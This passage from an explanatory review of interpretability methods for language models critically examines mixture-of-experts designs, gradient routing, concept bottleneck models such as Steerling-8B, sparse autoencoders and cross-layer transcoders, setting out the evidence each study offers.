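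### More experts with narrower jobs

A layer with eight experts cannot give each topic its own expert, however well the router works. Several designs therefore try to add many more experts without adding weights in proportion.

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, run all the experts on every input, which avoids the abrupt choice of the top *k* and the training problems it causes. The layer computes

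*y* = Σ *a*ₙ *W*ₙ *z*, summed over all experts *n*

where *z* is the input, *W*ₙ is the weight matrix of expert *n*, and the coefficients *a*ₙ add up to 1 and may be exactly zero. To make this affordable, they build every *W*ₙ from the same *R* simple matrices, each made from one input direction and one output direction. The experts differ only in how much of each they use. With *N* experts, *I* inputs and *O* outputs, this reduces the number of weights from *N* × *I* × *O* to *R* × (*N* + *I* + *O*). For 256 experts with 768 inputs and outputs, separate matrices would take about 151 million weights, while 512 shared ones would take about 0.9 million.

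The researchers added such layers to CLIP, an existing image model, and continued training it to classify photographs. With 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while with 256, many experts handled a single class or a broader category such as one kind of animal. The researchers also used combinations of experts to correct demographic bias by hand in a classifier of celebrity faces. They trained language and image models of up to about 100 million parameters with these layers throughout, and the models performed comparably to ones with ordinary MLPs. However, the evidence of specialisation in those models consists of selected examples.

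*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses far more experts, 262,144 in every layer. In the simpler of its two designs, the layer stores 512 bottom halves *U*ᵢ and 512 top halves *V*ⱼ. Any bottom half and any top half can form an expert *V*ⱼσ(*U*ᵢ*x*), where σ is the nonlinear function, so the number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Training penalises uneven use, and it also directly encourages specialisation by penalising the spread of a token's score over several halves.

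Monet performed slightly worse than comparable dense models. Park and colleagues trained Monet models of 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, alongside dense models of nearly the same total size. At the largest size, the better Monet design averaged 0.511 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.520 for the dense model, and the gaps at the two smaller sizes were similar. They also claim that they can remove knowledge of a subject or a language by switching off the relevant experts, without reducing general performance.

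The paper's evidence about single experts is weaker. It labels one expert "Chemical Compounds", and the contexts where the router favours that expert most include formulas such as SO₂ and CCl₄. But other contexts contain "Formula F1 and Formula F2", which are apparently recipes in a nutrition study. "Letters in formulas and product codes" would describe these contexts better, but it is a less impressive concept.

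There is also a question of what an expert is in this design. The router scores the bottom and top halves separately and multiplies the two scores, *g*ᵢ and *g*′ⱼ, to weight each pair. For a single set of router scores, the sum over all the pairs then simplifies to

Σ *g*ᵢ *g*′ⱼ *V*ⱼσ(*U*ᵢ*x*) = (Σ *g*′ⱼ*V*ⱼ)(Σ *g*ᵢσ(*U*ᵢ*x*))

The layer blends the outputs of the selected bottom halves and passes the result through a blend of the selected top halves. Switching off one bottom half therefore affects all 512 experts that contain it. The layer's 262,144 experts are combinations of only 1,024 separately stored halves.

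### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues instead kept eight experts in their model, MoE-X, with two running on each token, and tried to make the neurons inside each expert easier to interpret. A standard expert is a small dense network, so its neurons can still be polysemantic, and a standard router selects experts only for performance. In MoE-X, the experts use the ReLU, which sets many of their neurons to zero. The router also favors experts that it estimates will have few active neurons. It makes this estimate from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running every expert.

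The design was tested on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides a set of known features. The coverage score measures how well the best single neuron for each feature detects it, averaged over all the features. The reconstruction score measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together. All the models below have eight layers and the same number of active parameters. The Switch model is a standard mixture of experts.

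| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal split | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical split | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's routing method is the cause, because it makes the experts' scores depend on one another and so keeps them from functioning independently. They call for re-evaluating the field, since many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence.

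Their own comparison also needs some care, because matching the active parameters leaves the Switch model and MoE-X with four times as many neurons in total as the dense model. Coverage depends on the best neuron for each property, so having more neurons helps even if the typical neuron is no clearer. In a preliminary experiment by the same team, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, although it had twice as many active neurons. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model.

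The improvement in reconstruction over the Switch model is more convincing, because the two models have the same number of neurons. Most of the improvement came from the ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. Adding the new router raised the score to 0.840. But the ReLU reduced both scores in a dense model, so its benefit may depend on having several experts.

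On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for the Switch model. The comparison with GPT-2 Small is uneven because MoE-X had 180 million active parameters and GPT-2 Small had 124 million. In an automated test of 1,000 components, descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2. Descriptions of neurons in the medium-sized MoE-X were more accurate.

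### Superposition inside the experts and between them

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to test whether experts remove superposition. In one comparison, a dense model had six dimensions in which to store 20 features, and an MoE model had three experts with two dimensions each, only one of which ran on each input. The dense model represented 10 features and the MoE model 8. Features in different experts could not interfere with one another, but at least one expert had to represent at least three features in two dimensions, so some features within it still overlapped.

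In larger toy models with 100 features, superposition decreased as the researchers divided the same number of dimensions among more experts. Their explanation, which follows Elhage and colleagues, is that a model with routing needs few resources to keep a rarely used feature separate.

The experts still had a lot of superposition. When all the features were equally important, the experts stored every one of them in superposition. When importance varied and the router started from ordinary random weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, and another 387 represented just one. The experts had less superposition than the dense model but a higher reconstruction loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The superposition left inside each expert is harder to measure in a real language model, because nobody knows the list of features.

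*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports tests on real models using probes, small classifiers trained to detect a concept from the activations of *k* neurons. In MoE models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score, while probes on dense models usually needed more neurons. This is some evidence that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic. It does not establish that they have only one meaning, because a neuron that detects one concept well on the test data may still respond to other things elsewhere.

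Every expert in a standard MoE writes to the whole residual stream, and the layer adds the contributions together, so clearer neurons inside the experts do not make their combined output any clearer. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of its 768 experts its own position among the 768 in the layer's output. Each expert reads the entire input but writes only to that position, and the router selects 38 experts for each token.

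The researchers trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens. They scored the output positions much as AutoInterp scores neurons, but corrected the scores to account for descriptions that fitted other positions equally well.

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Specificity of output positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
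| Separate outputs | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard MoE has by far the lowest loss and the least readable outputs. This is compatible with the results in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which concern neurons inside the experts. Separate outputs nearly doubled the specificity but eliminated most of the improvement in loss that experts normally provide. The new design appears to have no loss penalty relative to the dense model only because it has more than twice as many parameters. Its separation holds only for the output of one layer at a time, since attention and later layers can mix the positions again.

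### Choosing what each part will learn

In all these designs, training determines which topic goes to which expert. A developer who wants to be able to delete a model's knowledge of viruses would prefer to decide before training where that knowledge goes.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) trains separate parts of a network by controlling which parts each piece of training data updates. Each piece of data has a mask, with a number for every connection that the gradient passes through on its way back from the loss. The number is usually 1, which lets the gradient through, or 0, which blocks it. The mask affects only the updates, not how the network computes its predictions. The developer has to label some of the data, but not all of it, and doesn't have to specify masks for every connection.

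Suppose, for example, that a network has one input, always 1, and two weights *u* and *v* that start at zero, and that its output *u* + *v* should equal 1. The weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary training raises both to 0.5, and deleting *u* removes only half of what the network learned. If a mask blocks the gradient to *v*, then *u* rises to 1 while *v* stays at zero, and deleting *u* removes everything the network learned.

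The separation depends on the quality of the labels. If some texts about viruses are unlabeled, their updates reach the whole network, and other parts can learn the same facts. Parts may also come to depend on one another, because they all still contribute to the predictions during training. Deleting one could then damage abilities the developer wanted to keep.

Training the parts on different data from the start separates them more firmly. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains each expert in a family of language models separately on its own data set, and lets users leave an expert out when they run the model. If only one expert learned from a data set, leaving out that expert removes the data set's entire influence. The model may still reproduce some of the same facts, however, because another data set may have contained them.

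### Removing a part and understanding it

Both methods are designed to make parts removable, which is a different goal from making them understandable. An expert trained only on medical papers may be easy to leave out, but it can still be an ordinary MLP with thousands of polysemantic neurons. Knowing which papers it learned from does not explain how it turns a list of symptoms into a diagnosis. Conversely, the TopK model's neurons had clear meanings, but for one prompt, removing a whole circuit of them barely changed the prediction.

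The two claims also require different evidence. To show that a part can be removed, a researcher needs to measure what the model loses on the intended subject and on everything else, including texts that mix the two, and how quickly a little further training restores the ability. To show that somebody understands a part, the researcher needs a description that predicts when the part is active on new text and what happens if its activity changes. Monet's results on removing subjects are evidence of the first kind. MoE-X's chess scores are relevant only to the second claim, and they only test predictions of when neurons are active.

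Mankash and colleagues tested interventions as well as descriptions. Their model with separate outputs continues "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They recorded the values of seven output positions that were active on this prompt, then added those values while the model processed "A rectangle has four". This changed the predicted next word from "sides" to "degrees".

They also used output positions to make the model refuse hazardous requests. A detector reads 15 positions, and when it flags a request, the procedure adds a fixed pattern of values, recorded from a single refusal, to seven positions. The model began to refuse 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. With a similar procedure, the dense model began to refuse 2 of the hazardous requests and none of the harmless ones. The separate outputs made the model much easier to control, but the researchers could copy the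 values of a refusal without knowing how the model arrives at one.

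## Training a layer of named concepts

With sparse weights, sparse activations or experts, researchers still have to work out what each part represents after training. A designer can instead list the concepts first, train one layer of the network to detect them, and make every prediction pass through that layer. Each part of the layer then has a name from the start.

### From concepts to a diagnosis

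*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gave this design its name. In one of the paper's examples, a network *g* turns an X-ray *x* into a short list of concept scores, such as whether bone spurs are present, and a function *f* predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The prediction is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)). If *g* misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that score and use *f* to recalculate the severity.

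Each training example needs labels for both the concepts and the final answer, and each kind of label has its own loss. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine the losses. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn at once, and a weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the task loss. All three had errors comparable to those of a standard network without the bottleneck.

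According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), methods based on labelled attributes go back to 2009, before the idea had its current name, but the need to label every example held them back. For images, models trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, have since removed that need. The problem is harder for a language model because it learns from over a trillion tokens and has to predict every kind of text.

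### Labelling the training text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers found no existing list of concepts broad enough to label the model's training text, so they built one with an automated pipeline called Atlas.

Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. It splits them into 44 million chunks, mostly of 150 to 256 tokens, and a language model writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon, for example, gets tags such as "anime", "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted". This produces 14 million distinct tags, many of them near-duplicates. Atlas then groups tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discards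 about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model names the rest, and Atlas merges clusters that express the same idea, which leaves over 33,000 concepts. Nearly all describe subject matter, but about 80 describe tone.

Finally, the team trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to any chunk and ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. The labels became less accurate at this step. On a relevance scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present", a language model gave an average of 3.50 to the concepts derived from the original tags, but 2.94 to those the smaller model assigned to new text. The same language model had written the tags and named the clusters, though people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 higher. Steerling-8B therefore learned from labels that were mostly relevant but noisy.

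A language model can also give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks with that concept divided by its overall frequency. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these lists alone. They judged the list recognisable as a concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%.

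Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the method produces names people accept, although 34 concepts are about a tenth of a percent of the list. The words came from labelled text rather than from Steerling-8B, so the study does not show whether a unit trained on the label "ranked-choice voting" responds to ranked-choice voting and nothing else.

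### Splitting a prediction into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Like other transformers, it produces a final vector *h* at each position. The output head is a single matrix containing a vector *W*ᵧ for every token *y* in the vocabulary. The dot product *h* · *W*ᵧ is the token's logit, a score that the softmax turns into a probability.

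The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output head, and divides *h* into three parts:

*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*

The first sum covers the named concepts, where *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the activation of concept *i*, and *K*ᵢ is a direction learned for that concept. Because no list covers everything a language model needs, the second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual *ε* is the rest of *h*. In the final model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute at any position.

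The output head is linear, so multiplying each part by *W*ᵧ separately gives the same total:

logit of *y* = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Suppose, for example, that the model is filling in the word after "She weighed the", that *h* has only two numbers, and that these are simply the logits of "flour" and "acid". If *h* is (3, 2), the sum might look like this:

| Part of *h* | "flour" | "acid" |
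|---|---|---|
| Baking: 0.8 × (2, −1) | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Chemistry: 0.5 × (0, 2) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If these are the only two options, "flour" has a probability of 73%. We can calculate the effect of removing the baking concept without running the model again. Subtracting the concept's row leaves logits of 1.4 and 2.8, which lowers the probability of "flour" to 20%.

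Removing baking also raised the logit of "acid", although nothing about chemistry changed. Madsen and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted a concept about academic publishing, which promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore subtract only a concept's positive contributions. In the example, this leaves logits of 1.4 for "flour" and 2.0 for "acid", which gives "flour" a probability of 35%. To suppress a concept fully, they also push the transformer's earlier activations away from its direction. The effect of this second change can't be predicted from the sum, because later layers process the altered activations before they reach the concept module.

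### Why an exact sum is not enough

The three parts always add up to *h* because the residual is defined as *h* minus the other two. Attaching a list of random directions to an ordinary model would give an equally exact sum. In normal use, the module doesn't change the prediction, since the output head receives *h* with or without it. Removing a concept changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would add the concept back.

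The value of the decomposition therefore depends on training, which has to make the named concepts match their labels and keep the residual small. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss combines a concept's activations *k*ₜ at the chunk's hidden tokens into

1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

This is the probability that at least one of the tokens expresses the concept, if they are independent. A single token with an activation near 1 is enough to satisfy the loss. But 100 tokens with activations of 0.03 each combine to 0.95, so the labels don't determine where in a chunk a concept should be active.

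Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named concepts don't capture, and a third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also deletes the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend on it. The researchers kept the residual after testing smaller models without it. Without the residual, the loss was higher from the start, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

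Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts by adding the absolute contributions of the named and unnamed parts, then dividing by the total absolute contribution of those parts and the residual. For "flour" in the example, this share is (1.6 + 0.9)/3.0, or 83%. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% afterwards.

This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Madsen and colleagues give no separate share for the named concepts, and it could be much lower. In the example, the named concepts provide 53% of the total for "flour" but only 10% for "acid", because the contributions from baking and chemistry nearly cancel. People still have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, as they would neurons, so the result doesn't show that people can understand 88% of a prediction.

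Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative test. Removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Without the residual, the output is computed from the concept activations alone, so they evidently contain most of the information those benchmarks require. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how well the model performs with only the named ones.

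The announcement also reports that the model detects named concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a chunk with a given label scores higher than a chunk without it about 96% of the time. Another metric compares each concept's name with the tokens its direction promotes most. A language model rated the match at 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. This result is more surprising than the AUC because nothing in ordinary pretraining directly rewards the match, and the score was already 3.73 before the team trained the model to respond to steering.

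### Measuring the cost

To test whether the concept module makes a model weaker, the researchers trained smaller models of two kinds, ordinary next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of these four families, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep total computation within a budget about the same. They then found the best size for each budget and measured how the best loss fell as the budget grew.

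With ten times the compute, the fitted loss of next-token predictors fell by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that adding concepts causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. However, the offset is a difference between the exponents of the fitted curves, so the gap in loss narrows as compute increases.

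The researchers think the steeper improvement is partly an artefact. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Its large share raises the loss of the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. That share should shrink further in larger models if the list stays the same length, but the researchers hope to extend the list to millions of concepts.

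The researchers also describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets in the sweep run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only about 50. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude if it includes Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², but they report no version of that model without the module. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Its performance was therefore fairly predictable, which is useful for planning, but the result doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance at that size.

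The researchers instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Base model, average of 7 benchmarks | Instruction-trained, average of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

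The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers refers to their average score, which is 57.8 for the base models. OLMo 2 scores almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B. After instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 26% below the average of the peers in the table.

It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the concepts, because Steerling-8B also had less compute and different data. The researchers also describe two mistakes in its pretraining. They hid too many tokens in the later stages, which coincided with a decline on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and they included too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with both problems corrected raised the MMLU score from about 30% to 46%. Training an otherwise identical model without the concept module on the same data would isolate the module's effect.

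### Steering, and an outside objection

If a model uses its concepts, adding a concept's direction to its activations (steering) should make it write about that concept. Steering worked poorly after pretraining. The researchers tested 72 random concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. Steering produced more of the intended concept than naming it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered.

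They suspected that the model had never learned to respond to such additions, so they trained it to. In short phases of the later training, they added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating that concept and for predicting words typical of it. The scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for the writing. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher scores are weak evidence about how it makes ordinary predictions. A model can learn to write about baking when someone adds the baking direction, yet not rely on that direction at other times.

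All these results come from the developer, Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on the instruction-trained model. Guide Labs has published the base model's weights, so others can check many of the claims.

A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, responds to the release announcement and describes the model as little more than a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output head. Its main objection is that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The experiment without the residual partly answers this, because the predictions held up when only the concepts could produce them. But that experiment tested the named and unnamed concepts together, and the objection is about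 the named ones.

### The layers below

The concept module explains only the last step of the computation. The neurons and attention heads in the 32 transformer layers below it are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, calling inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and saying they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

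The form of the sum shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the model must choose between "42" and "43" as the answer to a calculation. An arithmetic concept contributes *k*(*K* · *W*₄₂) to one logit and *k*(*K* · *W*₄₃) to the other. Only *k* depends on the problem, and it is never negative, so the concept always favours the same number. The right answer must therefore depend on the residual or on a changing combination of concepts, which the layers below have already worked out. A list of active concepts could correctly show that the text is about arithmetic without showing how the model added two numbers. By contrast, the quote-closing circuit in the weight-sparse models shows how the model gets from the opening quote to the closing one.

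Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. The first estimates how much each input token affected the output, using the mask as a baseline. The mask is a more natural baseline than an arbitrary vector of zeros because the model learned during training that a mask means no information at that position. The second looks up training texts that resemble the output. Guide Labs' announcement presents these texts as the data that drove the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar to it.

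### When a concept carries more than its name

Even at the concept layer, an activation may carry information that its name doesn't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) studied this problem, known as leakage, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Suppose *g* gives bone spurs a score of 0.92 when the arthritis is severe and 0.90 when it is mild. Both scores mean that bone spurs are present, but *f* can use the difference to predict severity, which a reader wouldn't expect from the label.

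*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A bottleneck that used scores between 0 and 1 still classified the data accurately. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. Rounding may not always be enough, however, because Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu used post-hoc methods to examine which parts of the input the concepts depended on, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

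Madsen and colleagues reply that leakage doesn't make the sum wrong. If a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender, the sum still gives the correct effect of removing that concept, and only the name is incomplete. This is true, but the names are the main reason to prefer this layer to unlabelled directions.

They also try to prevent leakage. The concept loss keeps activations close to the labels, and early in pretraining the output head receives the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, which leaves less opportunity to pass on extra information. The model eventually has to work without labels, so training gradually switches to the predicted concepts until it uses only those. In small test models, the match between concept names and promoted tokens scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the switch was completed during pretraining, compared with 3.7 when labels still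 replaced half of the predictions. Steerling-8B switched completely only after pretraining, and its score held up. However, this score measures which tokens a concept's direction promotes, so it doesn't show whether the concept's activation leaks extra information.

The penalty on correlation applies between the named and unnamed parts, so it doesn't stop a named concept from carrying information about something else. It also detects only linear relationships. If one quantity is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second. The researchers chose a linear measure because the contributions to a logit add up linearly. This justifies the choice for dividing up the logit but not for detecting leakage. Even by this measure, instruction training made the separation worse, raising the penalty from 1.55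 to 2.86.

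## Decomposing activations after training

All the designs so far require training a new model, and Steerling-8B also needed a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither, because it learns its directions from the activations of an already trained model.

### Rewriting an activation as a short list

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x*, such as one token's residual stream at one layer, into a much longer list *z*. The decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

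*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Researchers call each entry of *z* a latent. Every latent has its own direction, which is a column of *D*, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The output for each token is therefore a list of active directions and their strengths. Researchers name the latents by reading the texts that activate them, as they do with neurons. The list describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it.

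An SAE can get feature strengths wrong, as the triangle of three features in two dimensions shows. If the rows of *E* and the columns of *D* are the three feature directions, and the offsets are zero, the latents are the same as that small network's outputs. When two features are active, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0, and the rebuilt point is only half as far from the origin as the real one. No choice of *E* and *b* gives the right strengths for every single feature and every pair. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this kind of encoding error among several separate reasons why an SAE can miss a feature, including gaps in the training data and a poor choice of sparsity rule.

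The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + 0.1*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 0.95. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed this bias by replacing the penalty with TopK, the rule that Korznikov and colleagues later applied to neurons. Another common rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Many latents can also stop activating during training. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% stopped, but changing the starting weights and the loss reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

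### Putting the reconstruction back into GPT-4

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether the missing part matters. To find out, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure the loss. Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with an autoencoder of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of GPT-4. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

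The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. For example, if a model's loss rises from 2 to 12 with the activation at zero, but only to 2.18 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction avoids 98.2% of the increase. But zeroing the residual stream ruins any model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Loss also falls very slowly late in training, so an increase of 0.18 can return a model to the loss it had reached with a small share of its pretraining compute.

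Newer figures of this kind are scarce. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) knew of no other published method that reported one. Their method, which decomposes weights, recovered between 8% and 27% of the pretraining compute of a small four-layer model. They decomposed the whole model rather than one layer, but the two models may also have differed in how efficiently they used training compute.

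More recent work on SAEs mostly reports other measures. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's existing Qwen3 chat models. In the smallest model, reconstructions of the residual stream and of MLP outputs generally preserved performance better than reconstructions of attention outputs. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 hardly changed the share of the activations' variance explained but generally brought the model's loss closer to normal. Evidently, a part of the activation that accounts for little of the variance can still matter for the prediction.

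### Imitating a layer

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output shows what the layer added to the residual stream, but not what caused the layer to add it. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but is trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Each latent therefore has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. For example, a latent might be active on "Denmark" and add a direction that promotes "Copenhagen".

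In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders at Anthropic. If *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l* and *y*ₗ is the output of that layer's MLP, the transcoder computes

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*y*′ₗ = Σ *D*ₖₗ*a*ₖ, summed over all layers *k* up to and including *l*

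where *D*ₖₗ holds the directions that latents in layer *k* write to layer *l*. Training minimises the squared error ‖*y*ₗ − *y*′ₗ‖², added up over all layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(*s* · ‖*D*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

where *s* is a constant and ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the combined length of everything latent *i* writes. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong latent costs little more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty comes close to counting active latents. Including ‖*D*ᵢ‖ prevents training from avoiding the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

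A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations because its latents can write to several layers at once. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT represented all of them in layer 1. However, the model works layer by layer. In the longer explanation, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, an interaction that the CLT does not show. If the model really does this, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

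To test how well the CLT imitates a model, the researchers substituted it for every MLP in a small 18-layer language model. With a CLT of 10 million latents, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong and easy tokens that it predicted with more than 80% confidence. On average, 88 latents were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A CLT with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token.

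### From latents to an attribution graph

A substitute that matches the model's predictions half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular one, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference to the reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their recorded values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

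With those values held fixed, each latent affects later ones in a simple way. The contribution of latent *s* to latent *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s*, and *w*ₛₜ measures how closely what *s* writes matches what *t* reads, after the residual stream and the attention heads have carried it forward. If *s* has a strength of 2 and the weight is 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. If another latent contributes 0.3, the total is 1.5, and *t* is active if this exceeds its threshold.

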